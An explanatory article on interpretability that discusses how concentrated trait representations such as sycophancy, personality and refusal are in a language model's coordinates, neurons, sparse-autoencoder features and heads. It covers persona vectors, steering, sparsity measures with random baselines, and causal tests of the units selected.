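# How sparse are trait representations in language models, and what that means for finding and editing traits

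## What is a trait representation, and what would make one sparse?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A trait is a stable behavioural tendency that a model shows across many prompts. For example, some chat models agree with their users too readily (sycophancy), some write like extraverts, and most refuse certain requests however the user phrases them. A trait's representation is a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with the trait. Researchers can find such patterns, and they can often strengthen or weaken a trait by altering its pattern.

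A trait's representation is sparse if it is concentrated in a small share of a model's units. Anyone who wants to find or edit a trait needs to know how sparse its representation is. If sycophancy depended on a dozen units out of a hundred thousand, an engineer could inspect them and switch them off, but if it depended a little on every unit, editing it would disturb everything else those units do. The term "sparse" is ambiguous because a model has several kinds of unit, and a trait can be concentrated in one kind but spread thinly over another.

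### Inside a transformer

Nearly every current language model is a transformer. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that runs to hundreds in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and sends the vector through a stack of layers. The layers do not replace the vector. Each one computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total is the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare to a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all the layers communicate through it. After $K$ additions the vector for a token is

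$$x = x_0 + c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_K,$$

where $x_0$ is the token's initial vector and each $c_k$ is the output of one component, meaning one attention layer or one MLP layer. The single numbers that make up $x$ are its coordinates.

An attention layer moves information between tokens. It has several heads that work in parallel, each taking information from the residual streams of earlier tokens and adding it to the stream of the current one. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, give the example of a model completing "Michael Jordan plays". One head carries "Michael" forward to the position of "Jordan", where later layers can combine the two names and retrieve the fact that this person plays basketball. Each head works in a small space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, and the layer adds their outputs together.

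An MLP layer (the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron) works on one token at a time. In its simplest form it computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x).$$

The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ turns the stream vector $x$ into a longer list of numbers. The function $\sigma$ then acts on each number separately. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. Finally, $W_{\text{out}}$ maps the list back to the size of the stream. Each entry of $\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$ is a neuron. One row of $W_{\text{in}}$ determines what the neuron responds to, and one column of $W_{\text{out}}$ determines what it adds to the stream when it is active. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates.

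### A trait as a direction

A vector of $d$ numbers can be pictured as an arrow in a space of $d$ dimensions. Much of the work on traits assumes that a model represents a property by a direction in this space, and that the further an activation reaches along the direction, the more strongly the property is present. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write this assumption as a sum in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If properties 1, 2 and so on have strengths $a_1, a_2, \dots$ and directions $w_1, w_2, \dots$, then the activation is $a_1w_1 + a_2w_2 + \dots$. An earlier example comes from word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". There is also an engineering reason to expect properties to be directions, since most of a network's arithmetic consists of linear maps, and a neuron can pick out a property in a single step if the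 property lies along a line.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some interpretable properties have a more complicated geometry than a single line. But for traits, assuming a single line has worked well enough that there is a standard method for finding it.

The recipe comes from Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, and Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) summarizes it. It takes only a trait's name and a description in ordinary language, and produces a trait direction, which they call a persona vector. They tested it on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mainly for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. *PERSONA*, by Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), applies the recipe to the ten poles of the Big Five personality dimensions and specifies the quantities used.

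1. A strong language model reads the description of the trait. It writes five pairs of opposing system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation), forty questions likely to bring the trait out, and a scoring rubric. To elicit sycophancy, one prompt that Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, used in their replication orders the model to "Agree with their opinions and tell them what they want to hear". Its counterpart asks for candour.
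2. The model under study answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt. The other half stays in reserve for testing.
3. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and the researchers throw out answers in which the prompt did not take. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) keeps a pair only if the positive answer scores at least 50 and the negative one below 50. Wu and Henriksson also demand a score of at least 50 for coherence.
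4. The researchers record the residual stream at each layer while the model processes the answers, and average it over the tokens of each answer. They then average over all answers that show the trait, average over all that do not, and subtract:

$$v_\ell = \text{mean}(h_\ell \mid \text{trait shown}) - \text{mean}(h_\ell \mid \text{trait not shown}),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the averaged stream at layer $\ell$.

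5. They pick the layer where the vector works best and test it by steering, which means adding a multiple of the vector to the stream while the model writes: $h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell$. A positive $\alpha$ should produce more of the trait and a negative $\alpha$ less.

The recipe would show very little without the steering test, because a difference of averages picks up everything that separates the two sets of answers. If the sycophantic answers are also longer and have more exclamation marks, the vector includes those differences too. Steering at least shows that the vector affects the trait. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the judge's score for "outgoing" was 45.4 without steering, 97.7 at $\alpha = 2$ and 23.2 at $\alpha = -1$. Other traits moved less. "Dependable" started at 93.5 and had little room to rise, and "self-interested" rose only from 7.7 to 20.8, which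 Feng and colleagues attribute to the model's safety training.

A successful steering test does not show that the vector contains only the trait. Wu and Henriksson steered Qwen3-4B, a small open model, while it wrote short answers to school exam questions. The answers got worse when they steered it towards the benign-sounding poles "serious" and "factual", and also when they steered it towards the negative pole of each of the other five traits. They conclude that persona vectors often act as general perturbations rather than clean controls. The larger Qwen3-32B showed no significant loss under the same treatment, so the problem depends at least partly on how well a given model tolerates steering.

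Step 4 computes each coordinate of a persona vector as the difference between two averages over noisy samples. Such a difference is almost never exactly zero, so no persona vector is sparse in the strict mathematical sense of being mostly zeros. It is more useful to ask whether a few coordinates account for most of the vector's length, which requires a numerical measure and something to compare it with.

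### Why one would expect a trait to be spread out

Some neurons stand for one thing, but most of those that researchers have examined in language models respond to several unrelated things. These neurons are called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

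The leading explanation is superposition. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number that fit grows exponentially with $d$ if they only need to be nearly at right angles. A network can therefore store many more properties than it has dimensions, but the properties interfere with each other, so when one is present, others seem to be slightly present too. This interference does little harm if each property is rarely present, because two properties then seldom occur together.

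Elhage, Hume and colleagues observed this in a toy network that had to represent five properties in two dimensions. When all five were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a direction each, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five and arranged them as a regular pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart. If one property is present at strength 1, projecting onto a neighbour's direction therefore gives a false reading of cos 72° ≈ 0.31. Projecting onto either of the two far directions gives about −0.81, which a ReLU turns into zero.

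If a layer represents more properties than it has neurons, the properties cannot each have their own neuron, so at least some neurons must help represent several. A property's direction will then usually involve many neurons. Since a trait is one of these properties, its direction should too.

This is only an expectation, and it is weaker for traits than it first looks. The toy networks produced single-purpose neurons as well as polysemantic ones. Superposition also helps only with properties that are rarely present, and some traits are present nearly all the time. A polite chat model, for example, is polite in almost every answer. In the toy network, each property that was always present got its own direction if it was important enough. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at once, which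 rules superposition out, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a single on-off neuron and four equally likely situations, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron responds to only one situation, the model's average prediction error is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it responds to two, the error is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training lowers the error, so it favours the neuron that responds to two. How far a given trait spreads over neurons therefore has to be measured.

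### Sparse autoencoders

If neurons are the wrong units, perhaps one can compute better ones. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on a language model's activations to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large stock. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, who trained a set of them for the Qwen3 models, give the two equations. For an activation $x$ with $n$ numbers, an encoder computes

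$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

a list of $m$ numbers with $m$ much larger than $n$, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from the list:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary. Each column is a direction in activation space, and the matching entry of $f(x)$, called its activation, is the amount of that direction in $x$. A direction together with its activation is a feature, though writers on superposition often use "feature" for any property that a network represents. The matching row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when the feature counts as present, and *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) calls this row the feature's detector.

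Training minimises two quantities at once:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f(x) \rVert_1.$$

The left-hand term penalises bad reconstructions. The right-hand term adds up the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. Newer designs enforce the zeros more directly. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE, the type that He and colleagues use, learns a threshold for each feature, sets activations below it to zero, and is penalised for the number of features that remain active. Their dictionaries for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of the three models they covered, have about 16,000 or 65,000 features. A token activates 80 or 160 of these on average, which is about one in 200 for the smaller dictionary at the stricter setting.

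The SAE's output is sparse because the SAE is trained to make it sparse. Finding that few features are active on a token is therefore not a discovery about the language model. Also, $\hat{x}$ only approximates $x$, so any part of a trait that lies in the reconstruction error will not appear in any list of features. Whether a persona vector breaks down into a few features is an open empirical question, because the training objective has no term for traits.

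### Five things "sparse" can mean

Claims that a trait is sparse fall into at least five groups, according to the unit that the researchers counted.

| Sparse in | What the researchers count | What a sparse result would say |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | Numbers in the residual stream vector | A few coordinates hold most of the trait direction's length |
| Neurons | Hidden units of the MLP layers | Changing a few neurons changes the trait |
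| Features | Directions in an SAE's dictionary | A few features make up the trait direction, or reproduce its effect |
| Heads or weights | Attention heads, or single entries of the weight matrices | The trait depends on a few heads, or on a small share of the weights |
| Inputs | Tokens or prompts | The unit or direction is inactive on most text |

You can infer little about the other rows from a result in one. Suppose a trait depended on exactly one neuron. That neuron adds a column of $W_{\text{out}}$ to the stream, and the column can have a sizeable number in every coordinate, so the trait could be as sparse as possible in neurons and not at all sparse in coordinates. A trait that matched a single SAE feature could also be dense in coordinates, because SAE training doesn't push the entries of a decoder column toward zero.

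Sparsity over inputs is the sense most likely to mislead. A property that appears in one prompt out of a million may involve every neuron in the layer when it does. On the superposition account, sparsity over inputs even works against sparsity over neurons, because a network can overlap properties when they are rare, and the overlap spreads each one over many neurons.

A representation can be low-dimensional without being sparse. A trait direction is one-dimensional because it is a single line, but it may still use all of the stream's coordinates. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger example of low dimension. It used a recipe much like the one for persona vectors to extract vectors for 275 characters, from "analyst" to "ghost", in three open models. It then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies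 most. Although the stream has thousands of dimensions, between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among the characters. A parallel analysis of 240 traits also gave a space of few dimensions. Each of the few directions found for characters is still a list of thousands of numbers, and the analysis does not show whether most of those numbers are close to zero.

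### Sparsity depends on the axes

Whether a vector has few large coordinates depends on the axes along which one measures it. Take a residual stream with only two coordinates and a trait direction $v = (1, 0)$. All of its length lies in the first coordinate, which is as sparse as a vector can be. Now turn the axes, so that every vector in the stream rotates by an angle $\theta$:

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Qv = (\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta).$$

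At 45 degrees the trait direction becomes $(0.71, 0.71)$. It has the same length as before, but the two coordinates now share it equally.

In a transformer this rotation need not change the model's behaviour at all. Replace $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ with $QW_{\text{out}}$. Since $Q^\top Q$ is the identity, the MLP layer now computes

$$QW_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}Q^\top Qx) = Q\,\text{MLP}(x),$$

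which is its old output in the new axes. The neurons receive exactly the numbers they received before. *SliceGPT* (2024), which introduces a method for shrinking models, proves that this works for a whole transformer, provided one applies the rotation everywhere from the initial token vectors to the final output. *QuaRot* (2024) uses the same theorem to run models at low numerical precision. There is one complication. Some models normalise the stream with LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the coordinates and thereby treats one direction as special. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that one must then first rewrite the model in an equivalent form that uses RMSNorm, a normalisation that rotation does not affect.

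Two models can thus give identical answers to every prompt while the sycophancy direction is concentrated in a few coordinates in one and spread across many in the other. This kind of sparsity depends on the choice of coordinates, which can change without affecting what the model computes.

A rotation of the neurons, by contrast, doesn't cancel, because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately. For example, a ReLU turns $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate $(1, -1)$ by 45 degrees, we get $(1.41, 0)$, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. Elhage, Hume and colleagues say that neurons form a privileged basis, a set of axes that the architecture itself marks out, and that the residual stream has none. Rotating the stream doesn't change counts of heads, since each head still computes the same thing. It doesn't change counts of SAE features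 either if the encoder and decoder are rotated with it, though those counts depend on which dictionary one trained. It does change counts of individual weights, because multiplying $W_{\text{out}}$ by $Q$ mixes its entries, so a change confined to a few weights in one version of the model can involve thousands in another.

Trained models depart from this theory because some of their axes are special. If none were, a typical direction would put about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length on each of $d$ coordinates, or roughly 3% in a stream of 1,280. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found 20 to 60 coordinates with extreme values in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model of that width. When they randomly rotated the whole model, the extreme values disappeared from the rotated stream and the prediction error hardly changed, so the model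 did not need those coordinates. They mainly suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales updates separately for each weight and so treats the axes in which the weights are stored as special. A later post on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation with an experiment on a 12-million-parameter model, in which replacing Adam with plain gradient descent made the special coordinates disappear.

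When a trait direction is concentrated in a few coordinates, these outliers are therefore the first explanation to check. They are large on all kinds of text, so they can easily be large in the difference between two averages, whatever the trait. We also can't expect the same coordinates to matter in another model. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, trained identically except for the random seed. An SAE from one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than a constant guess would. After a single rotation, fitted on one batch of activations, it reconstructed them almost as well as its own model's. These small models had learned much the same directions but stored them along unrelated axes. McCann has not tested models with ten billion parameters or more.

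## How is sparsity measured, and what result would count as sparse?

A trait direction in a mid-sized model is a list of about 4,000 numbers, and almost none of them is exactly zero. Whether the list counts as sparse depends on the measure used and on what a direction with no special structure would score. Measuring the list cannot show whether its large entries affect what the model does.

### Five measures of concentration

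The simplest measure is the count of non-zeros, $\lVert v\rVert_0 = \#\{i : v_i \neq 0\}$. It is 4 for $v = (3, 1, 1, 1)$. This count suits SAE activations, which contain exact zeros, but it is useless for a trait direction because an entry of 0.0001 counts as much as an entry of 100. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, call it completely inappropriate for noisy data. Counting only entries above a threshold is little better because the result depends on the threshold.

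The most common measure in work on traits is the number of units that hold a given share of the squared length. Sort the squared entries from largest to smallest and add them up until the sum reaches a share $p$ of the total:

$$k_p = \min\Big\{k : \sum_{i=1}^{k} v_{(i)}^2 \ \ge\ p\,\lVert v\rVert_2^2\Big\}.$$

The squared entries of the small vector are 9, 1, 1 and 1. The largest holds 75% of the total, so $k_{50} = 1$, while reaching 90% takes three entries. Researchers apply the same count to SAE features. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports that 48 of 16,384 features account for half the squared length of a steering vector for autonomy, and 315 account for 95%.

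The participation ratio needs no threshold:

$$PR(v) = \frac{\big(\sum_i v_i^2\big)^2}{\sum_i v_i^4}.$$

If $n$ entries are equally large and the rest are zero, the participation ratio equals $n$, so we can read it as an effective number of entries. For the small vector it is $12^2/84 \approx 1.7$. In papers on language models, the term usually refers to a different quantity. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) computes a participation ratio from the eigenvalues of the covariance of many activations, as physicists and neuroscientists do, to get the number of directions that the activations occupy together. Rotating the axes changes the single-vector version but not this one, so we can't infer anything about one from a low value of the other.

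The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of income or wealth. With the absolute values sorted from smallest to largest,

$$\text{Gini}(v) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{d}(2i - d - 1)\,|v|_{(i)}}{d\,\sum_{i=1}^{d}|v|_{(i)}}.$$

It is 0 when all entries are equally large and close to 1 when a single entry holds everything. Hoyer's measure has the same range and compares two ways of computing length:

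$$\text{Hoyer}(v) = \frac{\sqrt{d} - \lVert v\rVert_1/\lVert v\rVert_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1}.$$

Here $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values and $\lVert v\rVert_2$ is the ordinary length. The small vector scores 0.25 on Gini and 0.27 on Hoyer. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) applies both measures to the last hidden states of language models because exact zeros are rare there.

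Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures against six criteria, four of which economists had devised for inequality of wealth. The table gives their findings for the measures above, except the share of squared length, which they did not include in this form. They call the reciprocal of the participation ratio $\kappa_4$, and they count zeros instead of non-zeros so that a higher number always means sparser.

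| Criterion | Gini | Hoyer | 1/PR | Count of zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood: moving some size from a larger entry to a smaller one lowers sparsity | yes | yes | no | no |
| Scaling: multiplying every entry by a constant changes nothing | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Rising tide: adding a constant to every entry lowers sparsity | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Cloning: joining the vector to a copy of itself changes nothing | yes | no | no | no |
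| Bill Gates: making one entry ever larger raises sparsity | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Babies: adding zeros raises sparsity | yes | yes | no | yes |

Only the Gini index meets all six, but this is a weaker reason to prefer it than it seems. The participation ratio fails cloning and babies because it is a number of entries rather than a proportion, and dividing it by $d$ fixes both. It also fails Robin Hood, but only by a small amount. When $(0.3, 1, 2)$ becomes the slightly more equal $(0.31, 0.99, 2)$, the ratio should rise but instead falls from 1.523 to 1.518. Hoyer's measure fails only cloning, which doesn't matter when comparing vectors of the same length.

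### What a random direction scores

None of these measures has an agreed cut-off below which a vector counts as sparse. A natural comparison is a direction unrelated to the axes. In their study of special coordinates in the residual stream, Elhage and colleagues generate one in a standard way, by drawing each coordinate independently from a normal (Gaussian) distribution and rescaling the result. Such a direction favors no axis because independent normal numbers have the same distribution after any rotation. The Gaussian baseline for each measure is the score of such a vector, which can be calculated.

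Let each coordinate $z$ be a standard normal number, with density $\varphi$ and cumulative distribution $\Phi$. The coordinates larger than $t$ in absolute value make up a share $N(t)$ of all coordinates and hold a share $S(t)$ of the squared length:

$$N(t) = 2\,[1 - \Phi(t)], \qquad S(t) = \int_{|z|>t} z^2\varphi(z)\,dz = 2\,[\,t\varphi(t) + 1 - \Phi(t)\,].$$

Setting $S(t)$ to 0.5 gives $t \approx 1.54$, and $N(1.54)$ is about 12%. So the largest 12% or so of a random direction's coordinates, by absolute value, hold half its squared length. The same calculation gives 44% for a 90% share and 55% for a 95% share.

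The mean of $z^2$ is 1 and the mean of $z^4$ is 3, so the participation ratio is $d^2/(3d) = d/3$. With 4,096 coordinates, the ratio rarely differs from this value by more than about 5% by chance.

If a vector's $d$ entries are drawn independently from the same zero-mean Gaussian and $d$ is large, its Gini index is about 0.41 and its Hoyer measure is $1 - \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.20$. The Gini index equals the average gap between the sizes of two randomly chosen entries, divided by twice the average size $\mu$. The average gap can be found from the identity $|z_1 - z_2| + |z_1 + z_2| = 2\max(|z_1|, |z_2|)$. Both terms on the left average $\sqrt{2}\,\mu$, so the larger of the two sizes also averages $\sqrt{2}\,\mu$. The gap is twice the larger size minus the sum of the two sizes, so it averages $2\sqrt{2}\,\mu - 2\mu$. Dividing by $2\mu$ gives $\sqrt{2} - 1 \approx 0.41$.

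Finding 95% of a direction in half of its coordinates is little evidence of sparsity, because a random direction gives almost the same result. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51 to 54% of the coordinates hold 95% of the refusal direction in four models, compared with 55% for a random direction.

The Gaussian baseline applies only to coordinates at right angles to each other. It is the wrong standard for SAE features because their directions overlap, so their squared contributions need not add up to the squared length of the whole vector. It is also wrong for neurons, because many are inactive most of the time and the differences between their averages vary greatly in size whatever groups are compared. A fairer standard for both is the same calculation on a comparison unrelated to the trait, such as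 two random halves of the same answers.

Even when sparsity is measured over coordinates, a result above the baseline does not show that the trait is responsible, because the outlier coordinates described in the previous section can produce the same result. If one coordinate is 20 times the typical size of the 1,279 others, it holds $400/(400 + 1{,}279)$, or 24%, of the direction's squared length. One therefore also needs to compare the trait direction with directions for unrelated properties from the same layer of the same model.

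### One vector with contradictory scores

The measures can disagree widely about the same vector. For example, a direction with a total squared length of 1 might have 4,096 coordinates, one of which holds half the squared length while the other 4,095 are Gaussian. The large coordinate contributes $0.5^2 = 0.25$ to the sum of fourth powers, and the others together contribute $3 \times 0.5^2/4{,}095 \approx 0.0002$. The participation ratio is therefore $1/0.2502$, or about 4, even though the other 4,095 coordinates hold half the squared length.

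The large coordinate supplies 50% of the squared length, so reaching 95% takes another 45%, which is nine tenths of what the other coordinates hold. By the baseline calculation, the largest 44% of a Gaussian vector's coordinates hold nine tenths of its squared length. Here that is about 1,820 coordinates.

| Measure | Random direction | One coordinate holds half |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates for 50% of squared length | 508 | 1 |
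| Coordinates for 90% | 1,821 | 1,295 |
| Coordinates for 95% | 2,265 | about 1,820 |
| Participation ratio | 1,365 | 4 |
| Gini index | 0.414 | 0.425 |
| Hoyer's measure | 0.205 | 0.432 |

This direction has four coordinates by the participation ratio and 1,820 by the 95% share, while its Gini index is almost the same as a random direction's. All three measurements are correct, but they weigh the entries differently. The participation ratio uses fourth powers, so it depends almost entirely on the largest entries. The Gini index weighs all 4,096 sizes, so a single entry makes little difference. A paper that reports only one number can therefore make the same vector look sparse or dense. Reporting the 50%, 90% and 95% shares together avoids this because they show the shape of the whole distribution.

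The more useful description depends on what the 4,095 small coordinates do. They may be sampling noise from averaging too few answers, in which case the trait lies in one coordinate and the 95% share mostly measures noise. But if they jointly carry half of the trait's effect, editing only the large coordinate will miss that half. Testing this requires changing the small coordinates and observing how the model's behavior changes.

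### How researchers search for the units

Researchers often have no ready-made vector to measure for neurons, heads and features, so they first have to select the units associated with a trait. The selection method affects how many they find.

**Sparse probes.** A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) limited probes to at most $k$ neurons and measured how accuracy changed as $k$ fell from 256 to 1. If one neuron predicts a property almost as well as 256 do, that neuron is enough to detect it. Testing every set of $k$ neurons is feasible only when $k$ is very small, so they mostly trained a probe, kept the neurons with the largest weights, retrained on those and repeated. They tested seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters on more than 100 properties. These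 were properties of the text, such as being in French or being Python code, not traits of the model.

Some features had a neuron of their own, while others needed several. No single neuron reliably identified the phrase "social security", because each one also responded to many unrelated phrases, but the sum of three neurons identified it almost perfectly. Gurnee and colleagues caution that needing several neurons does not prove superposition. A property such as "living female soccer player" may need three neurons because it has three parts, each with a neuron that responds only to that part. The same could be true of sycophancy if a model represents agreement and flattery separately.

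**L1-penalised probes.** Instead of fixing $k$, one can charge the probe for the size of its weights. For examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i = \pm 1$, it minimises

$$\sum_i \log\!\big(1 + e^{-y_i(w\cdot x_i + b)}\big) + \lambda\,\lVert w\rVert_1,$$

and the penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, used such a probe to look for neurons that go with making things up. They had Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, answer each question ten times, and kept only the questions that it got right every time or never. They then fitted the probe to the contributions of all 348,160 neurons. It retained between four and nine, depending on the set of questions.

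Such a small number partly reflects the strength of the penalty, which also makes the choice of neurons arbitrary when several carry the same information. If two neurons always have equal activations, the weights $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ give the same predictions and incur the same penalty, so which neuron is selected depends on incidental details of the data. An L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, is half as large for $(0.5, 0.5)$ as for $(1, 0)$, so the probe splits the weight between the two neurons. Comparing the top-ranked neurons under each penalty is therefore a quick test of whether other neurons carry nearly the same information as those in the sparse selection.

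**Ranking by effect size.** One can also score each neuron separately. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DPN-LE*, a method for editing personality traits, compare 1,000 pairs of samples high and low in a trait and compute Cohen's $d$ for each neuron:

$$d_{\text{Cohen}} = \frac{\text{mean}_{\text{high}} - \text{mean}_{\text{low}}}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{pooled}}$ is the typical spread within a group. They keep neurons for which the value exceeds a threshold such as 0.8 in either direction. If activations are normally distributed, a randomly chosen high sample then exceeds a randomly chosen low one about 71% of the time. Since effect size alone may let in too many neurons, they also require the raw difference in means to be among the largest in the model. About 0.5% of neurons pass both tests. That percentage isn't a measurement of how sparse the trait is, because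 a cut-off at a fixed quantile limits the number of neurons in advance. A looser cut-off in the same work lets in up to 3%.

**Attribution by gradients.** Probes and effect sizes look only at activations. Gradient methods estimate how much each unit contributes to the output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used pairs of prompts such as "The parents" and "The parent", and took as their metric $m$ the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". To a first approximation, the contribution of a unit with activation $u$ is

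$$\Delta u \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial u},$$

where $\Delta u$ is the change in its activation between the two prompts. This approximation can go badly wrong. Suppose that $m$ rises with $u$ up to $u = 1$ and then stays flat, and that $u$ goes from 0 to 2. The gradient at the end point is zero, so the unit gets no credit, although it raised $m$ by 1. The method of integrated gradients averages the gradient along the way from 0 to 2, which gives 0.5, and $2 \times 0.5 = 1$ is right. Arora and colleagues got better results from RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear ones fitted to the prompt at hand and needs a single gradient calculation where their integrated gradients took ten.

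Computing gradients requires a metric that varies smoothly with the activations. The relative probability of "is" and "are" varies this way, but a judge's score for a whole sampled answer does not. Applying the method to a trait therefore requires a proxy, such as the difference in probability between an agreeing and a disagreeing reply, and the accuracy of the result depends on how well the proxy measures the trait.

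The most direct method is to disable units and see how the model's behaviour changes. Gurnee and colleagues zeroed the activation of a neuron that responds to French. In their smallest model, this raised the prediction error on French text by 8% and left other text nearly unaffected. In the largest, disabling one French neuron raised the error on French text by only 0.2%. Many experimenters prefer to hold a unit at its average activation, because the unit may never be zero in normal use and the unusual value may itself make the model fail.

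With $n$ units there are $2^n$ sets to try, so searches usually remove the least important unit, test again, and continue until the behaviour suffers. If either of two units can do the same job, removing one doesn't affect the behaviour but makes the other necessary. The search therefore ends with a set that works, but another run that removed units in a different order might have ended with a different set.

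### Predicting a trait and causing it

A unit can predict a trait without contributing to it. For example, if a neuron responds to the exclamation marks in sycophantic answers, switching it off would leave the model just as sycophantic. A neuron with the same activation on every prompt predicts nothing, but the trait may still depend on it.

*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested probes for hallucinated answers in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answering medical questions. The probes had an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.86. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one, and guessing gives 0.5. The individually most predictive neurons outperformed random neurons from the same layer only in small sets, mainly below 50 neurons. From about 300 neurons upwards, random sets did equally well.

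Steering the selected neurons changed the model's output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, and the confidence interval for the difference included zero. None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage for targeted steering after correction for multiple tests. Some combinations had fewer than 50 hallucinated answers in the test set, too few to detect a modest effect, but those with more gave the same result. The experiment tested steering at only one layer, so interventions at several layers could still succeed.

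Personality traits show a milder version of this gap between prediction and control. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer a Big Five questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, then fitted directions that predict the scores from the model's activations. The directions cleanly separated adjectives associated with high scores from those associated with low scores. Steering along them changed the model's answers in the easier task, picking statements about itself from a list, but had limited influence on free text.

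### Sufficient sets and necessary sets

A set of units is causally sufficient for a trait if manipulating it alone reproduces most of the effect on the trait, and causally necessary if the trait is lost without it. Two units are each sufficient but not necessary if either can produce the trait alone, and necessary but not sufficient if the trait requires both.

Arora and colleagues measure the two properties separately. Let $m(C)$ be the metric when only the units in a set $C$ work normally and all others are held at their averages. Let $m(M)$ be its value for the intact model and $m(\varnothing)$ its value when every unit is held at its average. With $\bar{C}$ for all units outside $C$,

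$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

A sufficient set has a faithfulness near 1. A necessary set has a completeness near 0, which, despite the name, means that little of the behaviour survives when the set is disabled. On the grammar task in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons came close to both values. This count treats the same neuron at two token positions as two neurons, and choosing between "is" and "are" is a much narrower behaviour than a trait.

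Most work on traits uses a weaker test of sufficiency, in which researchers steer a few units and leave the rest of the model running. If the trait changes, those units are enough to influence it, but turning that influence into behaviour may still depend mostly on the other units. The model may also use different units when it shows the trait without steering. For example, steering ten neurons may make a model sycophantic even though its usual sycophancy comes from other units. This kind of sufficiency is enough for an engineer who wants to control a trait, but necessity matters more for removing one, because any mechanism left intact can still produce it.

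### The controls that a claim needs

Disabling almost any units, or shifting their activations, changes a model somewhat, so the effect of the selected units should be compared with the effect of random units. The random set should have the same number of units in each layer as the selected set, as in Cavus and colleagues' experiments. Layers differ in how large their activations are and in how much computation follows them, so without this matching, a difference between layers can be mistaken for a difference between neurons. The comparison also needs many random sets, because a single one might have an unusually small effect and make the selected units look special.

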